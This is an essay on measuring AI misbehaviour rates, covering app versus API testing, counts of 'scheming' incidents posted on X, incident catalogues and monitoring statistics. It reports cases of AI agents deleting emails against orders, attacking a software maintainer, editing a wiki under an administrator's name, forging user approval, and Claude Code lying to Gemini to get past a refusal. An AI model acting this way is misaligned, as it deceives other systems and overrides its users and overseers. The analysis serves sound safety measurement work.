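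Some of the difference between two routes, such as an app and an API, is ordinary randomness, and a good comparison has to measure it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to the app and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. On average, the app and API answers shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. When the researchers asked the same app the same question again, the overlap was only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini, so switching to the API roughly halved an overlap that was already low.

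The gap between app and API results also varies by product. In the summer of 2026, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put questions about mental health to free apps and to comparable models through APIs. ChatGPT gave no sources in 14.5% of its app replies, but the OpenAI model gave none in 49.7% of its API replies, because it searched the web for only about half of the questions. For Perplexity, the figures were 0.3% in the app and zero through the API. The ChatGPT gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because testers had instructions to repeat a question up to five times if an app gave no sources, whereas nobody repeated the API requests. Still, the API looks like a reasonable substitute for Perplexity's app and a poor one for ChatGPT's, at least for measuring how often replies lack sources.

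### Which model is answering?

Nguyen and colleagues could not match the models exactly, because the companies don't disclose which model answers users of their free apps. Paying users may get a different one. Scherr compared GPT-4o, which had left ChatGPT's free tier three weeks earlier, with GPT-5.2-chat, the standard model at the time, and GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid one. The paid model wrote the longest replies, averaging 423 words against 305 for GPT-5.2-chat, and they were less warm in tone. Scherr sent every prompt through the API, with added instructions that required self-help strategies and three recommended websites. As Scherr acknowledges, people who use the app may see different replies.

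The uncertainty is greater when researchers go through a reseller, a service that offers many companies' models through a single API. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained software to recognise 24 models by how they answer 55 questions. When the researchers requested GPT-5 from OpenAI's own API, the software identified 97% of the replies as GPT-5. Among the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

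The obvious explanation for the lowest shares is that the reseller swapped the model, but altered settings or shortened prompts could also change the replies. A swap could badly distort a test. At one reseller, the software identified 35% of replies as GPT-5. If the rest came from another model that misbehaves in 10% of replies, and GPT-5 itself does so in 2%, a tester would measure about 7% and attribute it to GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues used a reseller, OpenRouter, for their API conversations. Lin and colleagues anonymised the services they tested, so we can't tell from their results whether substitution affected the Princeton comparison. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the developer's own API.

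### What testers can't easily reproduce

Even a test in the right app with the right model differs from ordinary use. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, but Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next. The shopping and mental-health tests used logged-out sessions. None of these tests measured what happens to someone who has discussed the same belief with a chatbot for months. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes delusions worse but could not test this.

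The tester's location also affects the results, particularly when a product searches the web. All of Nguyen and colleagues' testers were in the United States. When they asked questions in Spanish, only 11.3% of the citations went to websites with a Spanish-speaking country's domain, and many of the others went to Spanish-language pages run by the US government. A user in Mexico might see a different mix. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent all their requests from the Netherlands, mostly in English, and warn against treating the results as typical of Dutch consumers.

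Another weakness is that simulated users don't behave like real ones. Kirgis and colleagues told their simulated user, Kimi K2, to be very trusting, to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking and never to end the conversation. Real people often leave, and Kireyev's study of refusals suggests that some leave because a chatbot won't go along with them. The simulation keeps such people talking for all 20 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at a hospital while still chatting, and GPT-5 played along. The team did not calibrate its simulated user against real conversations. A researcher with donated chats could do so by checking, for example, how often real users change the subject or give up after a chatbot disagrees. The model under test may also detect that the user is simulated and behave differently.

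Companies also limit how much testing anyone can do in an app. Consumer terms of service often forbid collecting replies automatically, and technical barriers can enforce the ban. When Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their browser, the sites blocked them, so they entered every prompt by hand. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did automate theirs, using a modified browser tool and a rotating set of Dutch home internet connections. These limits push researchers towards small samples in the app or large ones through the API, and the API results may not apply to the app.

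Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which makes it subject to the Digital Services Act's data-access rules. Vetted researchers could use those rules to request data on how common the situations in their tests are among European users.

### When an outside test is the best evidence

No company has its competitors' logs, so comparing products usually requires an outside test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the same questions to each product. When recommending something, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of replies, Gemini in 7%, and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) in 2%. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too large for chance or plausible grading errors to reverse. The figure for AI Overviews is less comparable because the researchers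 recovered a summary for only 134 of 351 searches.

The size of such a gap still depends on the choice of prompts. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o overall, but the two behaved much more alike in open-ended intellectual discussions. A test with more of these discussions would have shown a smaller improvement. If one product does better in every kind of situation tested, it stays ahead no matter how common each kind is.

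Outside testers can also choose questions whose answers they already know, while someone grading logs first has to find out whether a confident claim is true. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a daily test that ran for two weeks. Each day, software collected new articles from BBC services in six languages, turned them into factual questions, put these to several chatbots with web search switched on and scored the answers. Replaying last month's conversations could not test how chatbots handle that morning's news. The researchers chose the BBC partly because its articles are easy to find online, and they expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent sources.

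A single clear transcript from a test can also show that a behaviour occurs at all. In the Princeton conversations, GPT-4o in the app offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about vaccine tampering for a simulated user who was sinking into a conspiracy theory. This refutes any claim that the app's safeguards always prevent such replies, regardless of how many real users reach that point. Failing to observe a behaviour is much weaker evidence that it never occurs. If it appears in none of 14 conversations, the 95% upper limit on its probability is still about 19%, even for conversations of exactly the kind tested.

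## What can be inferred from cases that people post or report?

People who use AI systems every day run into misbehaviour that no tester thought to look for, and some post about it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X in *Scheming in the wild*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). They counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. Chatbots may have been getting worse at following instructions, as some headlines announced, but the count also depends on how many people use AI systems and how readily they post about them.

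### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. An agent that openly deletes files against its instructions would be included, so the total of 698 is not a count of deceptions.

| Step | Posts left |
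|---|---|
| Search X for an AI term, a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and an image or chatbot link | 3,391,950 |
| Screen with a fast language model, told to keep doubtful posts | 183,420 |
| Score with Claude Opus 4.6 and keep 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Merge posts about the same event | 698 |

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that is better explained by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or more, and 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter grader could have reduced the count to 182.

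To choose a grader, the team compared nine models' scores on 52 posts with the consensus of two experts. Opus agreed with the consensus somewhat better (a weighted kappa of 0.77) than the experts agreed with each other (0.70). But the team had picked the 52 posts to include clear examples, so they are weak evidence about false alarms among the 183,420. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 to 1 in 200 of those posts, that would account for all 895. False alarms are a less convincing explanation for the rise, because if they were a constant share of screened posts, they would have grown only 1.7-fold, as the posts did.

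Removing duplicates mattered because 112 of the 895 posts concerned one event, in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored orders to stop. Software merged similar posts, and the team then reviewed every group of three or more. Five posts about the coding tool Replit still count as five incidents, although two describe the same deleted database, two describe the same wiped codebase and one is a round-up. The database deletion also appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly change the total of 698 incidents.

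The scoring instructions also exclude posts in which the user seems paranoid or role-plays with the chatbot about its consciousness. This makes sense in a search for scheming, but it makes the count unsuitable for estimating how often chatbots reinforce delusions.

### How a constant rate can produce a fivefold rise

The number of reported cases is a product of three quantities:

reported cases = U × r × q

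Here U is the volume of use, r is the rate of the behaviour, and q is the chance that a case is noticed, posted and counted. The study measures only the product of the three, which rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. The next table uses invented values for the three factors, with r given per agent session.

| | Agent sessions | Rate | Cases | Chance that a case is posted and counted | Incidents counted |
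|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.65% | 65 |
| Last month, same rate | 24.5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 24,500 | 1.3% | 319 |
| Last month, rate doubled | 24.5 million | 1 in 500 | 49,000 | 0.65% | 319 |
| Last month, rate halved | 49 million | 1 in 2,000 | 24,500 | 1.3% | 319 |

The 4.9-fold rise is equally compatible with all three versions of the last month. Use could well have grown that much, because several companies released more capable coding agents during the study and OpenClaw appeared only in November 2025.

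Shaffer Shane and colleagues try to allow for changes in posting by comparing the incidents with two measures of discussion. Posts that passed the screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449 a month, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. This comparison makes it unlikely that the incidents rose merely because people posted more about AI in general. It is much weaker evidence about r, because discussion of AI can grow slowly while the use of agents grows quickly.

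Suppose that 1,000 of the 31,159 screened posts in the first month came from people who use coding agents, and that these people supplied all the incidents. If their posts grew 4.9-fold to 4,900 and everyone else's grew 1.6-fold, the total would still reach 53,449. Discussion would have risen 1.7-fold and incidents 4.9-fold, with no change in how often agents misbehave.

Posting habits can also change in ways that the comparison misses. An incident needs a transcript or screenshot to score 5, so the count would rise if users learned to attach one, even if they complained no more often. The study's very small p-values rule out only chance variation in the daily counts, not changes in posting habits. A regression that adjusts for both kinds of post still shows growth, but it too can adjust only for discussion. The researchers accept that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain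 the rise.

Even a real increase in the rate r could come from people giving agents riskier tasks rather than from models getting worse. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expects marketing to push people to do this.

The researchers compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report reactions to medicines. Medicine regulators can compare those reports with the number of prescriptions, but CLTR has no equivalent number. The 183,420 posts in the study can't serve as one, because they already looked suspicious, and hardly anyone posts sessions in which nothing went wrong. In a published criticism of the study, Satyen K. Bordoloi, a columnist writing for the technology company Sify, makes this mistake by dividing 698 by 183,420 and taking the result, about 0.4%, to mean that AI systems show no scheming more than 99% of the time.

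Bordoloi points out that the posts are skewed towards strange conversations, and would prefer a random sample of ordinary chats from about 100 users. That is the right kind of sample, but it is too small. If those users had 5,000 conversations between them and none showed the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be 6 per 10,000 conversations, and higher after accounting for the clustering of conversations by user.

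### The doubling in July

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and had reached a total of 1,664 by 9 August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) leads with this near-doubling.

The daily averages look less dramatic. There were 10.0 incidents a day in the last month of the original study, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July, so July returned to the level of February and March. The 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, only slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

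If the observatory's method stayed the same and the use of agents doubled between March and July, then r × q must have roughly halved. Agents may have become more obedient, or users may have stopped thinking that a disobedient agent was worth posting about. These counts therefore don't show that agents became twice as safe, and the fivefold rise in the original study doesn't show that they had become more dangerous.

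The observatory expects its figures to be too low because it counts only incidents that a user notices, recognises as important and posts on X. Eastern Eye adds that software developers posted most of this year's cases. The observatory is probably right that it undercounts cases, but the accuracy of the trend depends on whether the share it misses has changed.

### How reliable is a shared transcript?

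Shaffer Shane and colleagues distinguish screenshots from the public links that chatbots create for sharing a conversation. They write that the links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is reasonable for the text, because a link opens a page on the chatbot company's own site, but the text is not enough to establish why the model replied as it did.

Many chatbots can use standing instructions that a user has saved or facts from earlier chats, and a shared page may not show either. A user could save an instruction to report every task as finished, ask for a file that the model can't create, and share the false reply. The transcript would be genuine, but the model would appear to have lied unprompted. A user can also try a prompt repeatedly and share only the worst result. If a prompt produces a behaviour once in 1,000 attempts on average, a user who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of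 seeing the behaviour at least once.

In the study's highest-scoring incident, the only one to receive an 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer. Bordoloi objects that the agent's owner may have ordered the attack or told the agent to succeed by any means. The owner later published the agent's standing instructions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues report were not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour. This makes Bordoloi's explanation less likely, if the published instructions are complete.

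Links are also unavailable for much of the most important behaviour. Coding agents often work in a command line, so the evidence is usually a screenshot, which is easy to edit or crop. The scoring model checks whether a screenshot is plausible, so a competent forgery is likely to pass.

Some posts rely on the model's own confession. In one, an agent confronted by its user said it had recommended a technical design out of a "control bias". Models tend to agree with their users, so an accused model may confess to a motive it never had. A record showing that the agent deleted a file or never ran a test is much stronger evidence than its later explanation. The researchers give a similar warning about incidents that depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

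### Who chooses the cases?

Every collection of cases has a selection process, and the cases in it often reflect that process as much as the behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from over 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

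Anthropic's safety reports supplied 21 of the 44 cases. This reflects how much Anthropic publishes and is not evidence that its models misbehave more than others. METR also notes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

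OpenAI has also disclosed cases of its own, three of which are in METR's catalogue. OpenAI can search internal logs that nobody else sees, but it decides what to publish and when. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. From 26 May, they made some edits under an administrator's name. The case became public only in early September, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months.

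Even invited investigators can start with an incomplete record. METR (2026) examined an OpenAI case involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The team planned a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but returned twice in August. It made the last visit because it had found gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI then provided a fuller set.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 in the following three months (Atherton's next roundup). New entries rose by 36%, but they can describe older events, so this doesn't measure a rise in incidents. According to an earlier roundup (AI Incident Database, 2025), antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok were heavily covered, while operations in conflict regions that the international media rarely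 cover received little attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their study.

The OECD's incident monitor compiles entries automatically from news articles and had about 18,700 by the end of October 2026. It recorded CLTR's whole study of 698 incidents as a single entry drawn from 15 articles, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It also recorded the 306 incidents from July as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The number of entries is therefore closer to a count of news stories than to a count of things AI systems did.

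The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, whereas CLTR found that they had risen as a share of negative posts about AI. Both trends can be right because they cover different periods and measure incidents against different kinds of discussion. Neither measures incidents relative to how much AI is used.

| Collection | Who selects the cases | What it tends to miss | Delay |
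|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR's posts from X | Users, then search terms and a language model | Confidential work, consumer chats, deception that users don't notice | Potentially minutes after a post |
| METR's catalogue | Companies and METR's staff | Cases that companies did not catch or report | Depends on when companies publish |
| OpenAI's disclosures | OpenAI | Cases that it missed or has not published | Apparently many months in the wiki case |
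| News-based databases | Journalists, then editors or software | Technical cases and places with little press coverage | Days to months |

### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many cases are on neither. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

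Suppose list A contains 200 cases and list B contains 50, of which 10 are also on list A. List A therefore has 20% of the cases on list B. If appearing on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to appear on the other, list A should also have about 20% of all cases, which suggests a total of 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. In general,

estimated total = (cases on A × cases on B) / cases on both

Together, the lists contain 240 different cases, so about 760 would be on neither. Because they share only 10 cases, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the total of roughly 600 to 2,000.

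That interval assumes the lists are independent, which they are not if they draw on the same news stories. Suppose there are 1,000 cases but only 250 reach the news, and both lists use only the news. List A contains 200 of the 250, or 80%, so it should also contain about 80% of the 50 cases on list B. With an overlap of 40, the formula gives 200 × 50 / 40 = 250. This is the correct number of cases in the news, but it leaves out the other 750.

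In the extreme case, one list is made from the other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Because every case on the tracker is also in the database, the formula would give the number of cases in the database as the total, as if none were missing.

CLTR's posts and the AI Incident Database would make a better pair because they rely on different sources. They still aren't independent, since a post that spreads widely may become a news story, which makes the estimated total too low. If the lists define cases differently, the estimate will be too high. For example, if one list covers mostly coding agents and the other mostly deepfakes, few cases can appear on both. Missed matches also raise the estimate. Overlooking 5 of the 10 shared cases in the first example would double it to 2,000.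 Anyone trying this would need to restrict both lists to the same behaviour and period, then match the cases by hand.

Capture–recapture also can't count cases that had no chance of entering either list. If an agent lies about a test and nobody finds out, no user posts it and no journalist reports it. For deception, these undetected cases may matter most.

### From a case to a rate

One well-documented case proves that a behaviour can occur in real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then falsely claimed that the request was meant to help people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. If the record is genuine and complete, this case refutes any claim that deployed agents never deceive other models. It also gives researchers a specific situation to test.

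Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't establish a rate unless the volume of use is known. If 319 genuine cases occurred among 100 million agent sessions, the rate was at least about 3.2 per million sessions, however many cases went unreported. With 10 billion sessions, that lower limit would be a hundred times smaller. Without a figure for use, even 698,000 cases could come from a behaviour that is common or extremely rare.

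A lack of cases can be just as hard to interpret. The CLTR study found no cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, but users would have no way to observe it outside a test.

A company that holds the logs can learn much more from a posted case. Both the original study and the later count include agents that forged their user's approval, for example by inserting a message that the user never wrote. A developer could use the posts to define this behaviour, write a grader for it, and run the grader on a random sample of agent sessions. The logs would then provide both the number of cases and the number of sessions.

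## How should a measurement be repeated as models, users and graders change?

Suppose a company estimates in spring that a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 conversations, and in autumn that it occurs in 60. The model may have become worse. But people may also have brought it different problems, the company may have replaced its grader, or the sample may now include conversations that it used to leave out. To find out how much each contributed, the company has to change one thing at a time.

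### Four causes of a changed figure

The table does this with invented numbers. In spring the sample excluded chats with attachments, and in autumn it included them.

| Conversations | Grader | Rate per 100,000 | Cause of the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring sample | Old | 30 | |
| Spring sample | New | 40 | Grader (+10) |
| Autumn sample without attachments, weighted to spring's mix of use | New | 45 | Model (+5) |
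| Autumn sample without attachments, autumn's own mix | New | 52 | Users (+7) |
| Autumn sample with attachments | New | 60 | Data admitted (+8) |

The headline rate doubled, but the model accounts for only 5 of the 30 extra cases. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, so the company should choose the order before it sees the results.

The company can regrade the spring sample only if it still has those conversations. If privacy rules force it to delete them, it can run both graders on the same current sample before retiring the old grader. This is less reliable, because a grader's error rate can differ from one model's replies to another's.

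The third row shows the change that remains after the company has held the other factors in the table constant. It attributes all of this change to the model, including any part that comes from changes in what people ask within each kind of use. Replaying a fixed set of prompts to both models, with one grader, is a more direct test, but the prompts become less like current use over time. Replaying prompts also doesn't capture the model's influence on its users. If a new model keeps people talking for longer, the additional long conversations will appear in the table as a change in users, although the model caused them.

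While introducing a new model, a company can avoid much of this trouble by randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same weeks. The two groups then have similar users and the same grader and exclusions, and the result includes any effects that build up over a long conversation. Xu and colleagues describe how Pinterest compares groups in such experiments. Pinterest labels one large sample to estimate how often content with a given risk score belongs to a category, then applies those rates to every group. Errors in the rates affect both groups alike, so the estimated difference between groups can be much more precise than the estimate for either group.

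In one example from Pinterest, two separately labelled samples gave 3.83% and 3.67%, with overlapping intervals, while the daily differences under the shared rates were consistently negative. Pinterest altered its figures for confidentiality, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well it works. Comparing two versions of an AI model this way also requires a given score to mean the same thing for both. The method would fail if the new version's false claims were harder to recognise.

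### A rise among chats that users rated

Sharma and colleagues studied whether disempowerment potential in Claude conversations had grown. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats only for a limited time, so the researchers used chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which are kept for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and graded them all with the same instructions. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

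The same grader rated chats from every month, so a change of grader can't have caused the increase. The six riskiest topics made up a growing share of rated chats, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the mix of topics can't be the whole explanation. The timing roughly fits the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a more sudden rise.

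Who rates chats, and why, may also have changed. Suppose users rate 10,000 chats in a month. Of these, 6,000 are complaints about basic failures such as broken code, and 300 of the other 4,000 show the harmful pattern, which is 3% of the total. If a better model cuts the complaints to 2,000, the same 300 chats become 5% of the 6,000 rated chats that remain. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and their check on topics doesn't rule it out because it could happen within every topic.

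Chats with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average, so the measured rate would rise if satisfied users simply became more willing to click. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude changed. A better comparison would repeat the December 2025 sample of ordinary traffic, using the published prompts and definitions.

### The same endpoint, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues could hold many more conditions constant because their users were simulated. They compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from Spiral-Bench, an earlier project that had tested the same two OpenAI models in mid-August. They kept only the 14 opening messages that both projects had used, and used GPT-5's grades for both dates.

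In August, GPT-5 scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed, whereas a change in the grader or the simulated user should have shifted them too. The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenAI changed what it served as GPT-5, although there were only 14 conversations per model and the October requests went through a reseller.

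The endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, is meant to match the model currently in ChatGPT, so its behaviour can change while its name stays the same. The grader was a version of GPT-5 with a date in its name. Testers should request a dated version if they want to study one fixed model, or use the "latest" version and record the date of the test if they want to know what the public is getting.

### Two rounds of news questions

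In December 2024, according to Press Gazette, the BBC asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news. DW and other public broadcasters ran a second round from 24 May to 10 June 2025. Journalists found significant issues in 51% of replies in the first round and 45% in the second, but those figures cover different populations because the first round involved only the BBC and the second involved 22 organisations. The broadcasters' report therefore also compares BBC replies alone, where the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237.

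The 14-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval would be about 6 to 22 points if every reply were independent, but they aren't, because each question went to four assistants. If replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 3 to 25 points.

The harder problem is that several other things changed between the rounds:

| | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
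|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Enterprise version | Free version |
| Copilot and Perplexity | Pro versions | Free versions |
| Questions | Closer to the news of the day | Chosen further in advance |
| Refusals among BBC questions | 13 | 1 |

Choosing questions earlier left fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions. In the second round, staff also checked that there was clear evidence for each significant issue, which would have lowered the figure too if the first round had no equivalent check. Other changes work in the opposite direction, since free versions are probably no better than paid ones, and an assistant that stops refusing has to answer questions it previously avoided. The assistants probably improved, but 14 points is not a good estimate of how much.

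Repeating the December questions in June would not have solved this, because the same question can become easier or harder over time. A question about an earthquake's death toll is hard in the first week and easy once the count has settled. "Who is the Pope?" became harder in spring 2025, when Francis died and some assistants kept naming him. A news test needs new questions each round, asked at a fixed interval after the event. It also needs dated answers, so that a later grader judges old replies by what was true at the time, as the broadcasters told their journalists to do.

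By the time the broadcasters published the study in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so the results described a model that most users no longer had. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That is expensive because the research relies on human reviewers, and the second round took 271 journalists.

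For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Most answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly answered inconsistently. In those cases, a test on a single day could have recorded either answer. Daily repetition measures this ordinary variation, and a difference between two rounds of measurement means little unless it is larger.

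### New samples or the same users?

Someone who measures a rate per user can draw new users each round or follow the same ones. Let n be the number of users in each round, V the variance of one user's result, f the share of users who take part in both rounds, and ρ the correlation between a user's results in the two rounds. If V is the same in both rounds, then

variance of the difference = 2V(1 − fρ)/n

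The variance is 2V/n with entirely new users (f = 0) and falls to 2V(1 − ρ)/n with the same users (f = 1), because stable differences between people cancel out. For a rare behaviour, ρ is close to the share of affected users who are affected again in the next round. If that share is 30%, following the same users cuts the variance by 30% and the standard error by 16%.

The error from dropout can easily outweigh this gain. Suppose 100 of 10,000 panel members receive a bad reply in June, and the same 100 would receive one in September. Half of them leave before September, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The September rate is then 50 in 7,970, or 0.63%, so the behaviour seems to have fallen by more than a third even though nothing has changed. Recalculating June's rate for only the 7,970 who stayed also gives 0.63%, which removes the false decline. But the comparison then leaves out the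 people who left, who may have done so because of the behaviour.

A company with full logs gains little from following the same users and should normally draw a new random sample each time. Researchers with donated histories have fewer people, so a rotating panel suits them better. If they replace a quarter of the members each round, f is 0.75 and the variance still falls by 22%. They can also compare new and long-standing members in the same month to help check whether dropout has distorted the panel.

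### How many conversations does each round need?

To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing it, at the usual 5% significance level, each round needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, this gives 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001, or about 235,000 conversations per round.

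| First rate, per 100,000 | Second rate, per 100,000 | Conversations per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 4.3 million |
| 10 | 15 | 780,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 235,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 78,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

These numbers assume independent conversations and a perfect grader. A grader with perfect sensitivity but 99.9% specificity would add about 100 false alarms per 100,000 conversations to both rounds. The company would then have to distinguish 110 from 120, which takes about 1.8 million conversations per round. Detecting the model's share of the change in the first table, from 40 to 45, would take about 2.7 million conversations per round even with perfect grading. Most companies would have to report that change as too small to measure.

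### Checking every week without constant false alarms

A company that monitors a behaviour will want to check for changes more often than twice a year. If it tests every week at the 5% level and nothing changes, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing many behaviours also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty behaviours, each tested once and independently, it is 64%.

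The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 52 tests, the threshold for each would be about 0.1%, and the sample needed to detect a doubling would grow from 235,000 to about 515,000 conversations per round.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, use the accumulating data more efficiently. Suppose the established rate is 10 per 100,000 and the company wants to catch a doubling. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each case multiplies the score by 2, because a case is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each non-case multiplies it by 0.9998/0.9999, which is slightly below 1. If the rate hasn't changed, the average multiplier is

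0.0001 × 2 + 0.9999 × (0.9998/0.9999) = 1

so the score's average stays at 1 for as long as the company keeps counting. A score that is never negative and averages 1 can't have more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because those occasions alone would push the average above 1. A company that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often it looks.

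At 50,000 conversations a week, a week with the usual five cases multiplies the score by about 0.22, and a week with ten cases multiplies it by 6.9. If the rate has already doubled when monitoring begins, two weeks with ten cases each bring the score to 48 and set off the alarm. After 20 weeks with five cases each, the score is so close to zero that a doubling would take about four months to detect.

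The company can solve this by starting a new score every week and raising the alarm when any score reaches 1,040. Each score has at most a 1 in 1,040 chance of reaching that by luck, so the chance that any of 52 scores does so is at most 5%. If the rate doubles, the score started that week typically passes 1,040 in its fourth week. E. S. Page published a closely related method for factory inspection in 1954.

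The guarantee holds only if the reference rate is right and the cases are independent. Real rates can vary from week to week within one release, so a reference near the top of the range seen in ordinary weeks is safer. Even a correct alarm shows only that the measured rate has risen, and the company must still work out which of the four causes is responsible.

### Faults that come and go

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes what a monitoring system can miss. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the company's dates for two of them in *Anthropic status*. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more widely from 29 August. The other affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

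InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the performance problems first looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the faults went unnoticed internally for too long.

The first bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests early on and 16% at its peak. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of tasks and the bug raises this to 50% for affected requests. At the start, the overall failure rate would rise only to 10.3%, and detecting that increase would take about 140,000 tasks per round. At the peak, the rate would reach 16.4%, and detecting it would take about 440 tasks. A routine check of 1,000 tasks would probably have found the problem at the end of August but missed it at the beginning. The check must also follow the same path as users' requests,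 because Claude runs on three kinds of hardware and a test on one could miss a fault on another.

A second episode, in spring 2026, involved the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

| Change | Period |
|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April |
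| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April |

Someone who tested the tool on 5 April would have encountered the first two problems. On 12 April they would have encountered none, and on 18 April only the third. A test through the API would have found no problems on any of these dates, because the changes did not affect the API. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had also found no harm from the instruction about length, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

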